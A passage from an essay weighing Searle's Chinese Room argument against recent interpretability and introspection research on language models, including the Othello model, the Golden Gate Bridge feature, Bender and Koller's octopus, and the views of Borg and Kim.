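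Other evidence is less favourable. Kim also describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked 21 openly available models questions about language. They found no sign that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a similar model. Kim points out that the study didn't include the most capable models, which did best in Lindsey's experiments.

Because Lindsey intervened on the models' internal states, his results are good evidence that some of the models' reports depend on the states they describe. But they are weak evidence of understanding, since an ordinary computer can correctly report that its memory is nearly full. Searle's man could also take part in the experiment. If someone told him to add certain numbers to one of his sheets, he would do the usual calculations and hand out a Chinese sentence meaning "I notice a thought about elephants",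 without knowing that it was about elephants or thoughts.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that findings like these make it possible to ask precise questions about understanding. They begin with the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three degrees:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is their main example.
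- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as the Othello model does with its board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them, as the network that adds by rotation does.

They don't conclude that language models understand things as people do. A model has many mechanisms for the same task, some of them crude, which work side by side with little central control. For example, researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. Yet the content of the premises also affected the models' judgments. They were less willing to accept a valid argument with the premises that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions than an equally valid one about fruit.

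This account is a good guide to what a model can reliably do, and it shows why correct answers alone don't reveal whether a model has understood. But a defender of Searle can object to its starting assumption that understanding consists in having the right connections. On that assumption a formal system can obviously understand, but Searle's question was whether the connected things mean anything to the system.

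Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and declares the Chinese Room argument dead. It describes a graph with animals' deadliness on one axis and their speed on the other, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Language models place words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions, so the essay concludes that the models have semantics as well as syntax. But (10, 10) describes a tiger only because someone has labelled the axes. The essay considers the objection that such a map only relates words to one another, and answers that newer models can also recognise an apple through a camera. This is the robot reply, to which Searle had already responded by imagining himself inside the robot.

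### Is structure still form?

Several recent critics deny that internal structure brings a model any closer to meaning. Williams recounts a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that is close to Searle's. A brilliant octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, studies the messages until it can predict them, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It has learned how the word "coconut" is used in the messages, but it has no way to connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller say that however detailed its knowledge of the patterns becomes, it is still knowledge of form.

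*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom. On this view, meaning belongs to a practice in which people give reasons and hold one another to them. An internal model of the world is "a representation without a practice", so making it richer doesn't give it meaning. Searle traced meaning to the brain's causal powers instead, but he would have agreed that internal structure isn't enough to produce it.

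These critics are right that structure doesn't automatically amount to meaning, as the jar of coins shows, but they are less convincing if they mean that structure is irrelevant. Without structure, a model would have nothing that training could connect to coconuts, and nothing that could be right or wrong about them.

Kim summarises a middle position held by the philosopher Emma Borg. In a 2025 article, Borg argues that what language models write is meaningful because it belongs to an established human practice. The word "coconut" in a model's output gets its meaning from English speakers, much as someone who knows nothing about trees can still use the word "elm" to talk about elms. Borg distinguishes this from original intentionality, which is roughly what Searle called intrinsic intentionality, and suggests that it may make no sense to say that the models understand. Searle could accept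 most of this, since he never denied that the room's answers have a meaning for Chinese speakers. But Borg also suspects that original intentionality is several different skills, in which case a model might have some and lack others.

Kim similarly divides understanding into three dimensions: capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and having conscious experience. In Kim's view, the man in the room has only the third. Searle's story persuades us because we picture a man who follows a fixed rulebook, in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated marks, and can't tell what sort of topic he is dealing with. That was a fair picture of AI in 1980, but it doesn't fit models that learn their own representations and can sometimes report on them. Kim claims to have shown that the intuition behind Searle's argument no longer applies so obviously, not to have refuted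 the argument.

Kim is probably right about why the story is persuasive. But Searle's argument doesn't require the rulebook to be a list of unrelated marks. It could contain the weights of a trained language model, which normally stay fixed while the model answers. All the structure researchers have found would then be in the room, on the man's sheets of paper. If he were running the Othello model, a visitor with the right probes could find the board there, change one disc by altering some numbers, and watch the man hand out a different move. The man would be using the board to choose his moves without knowing he was playing a game.
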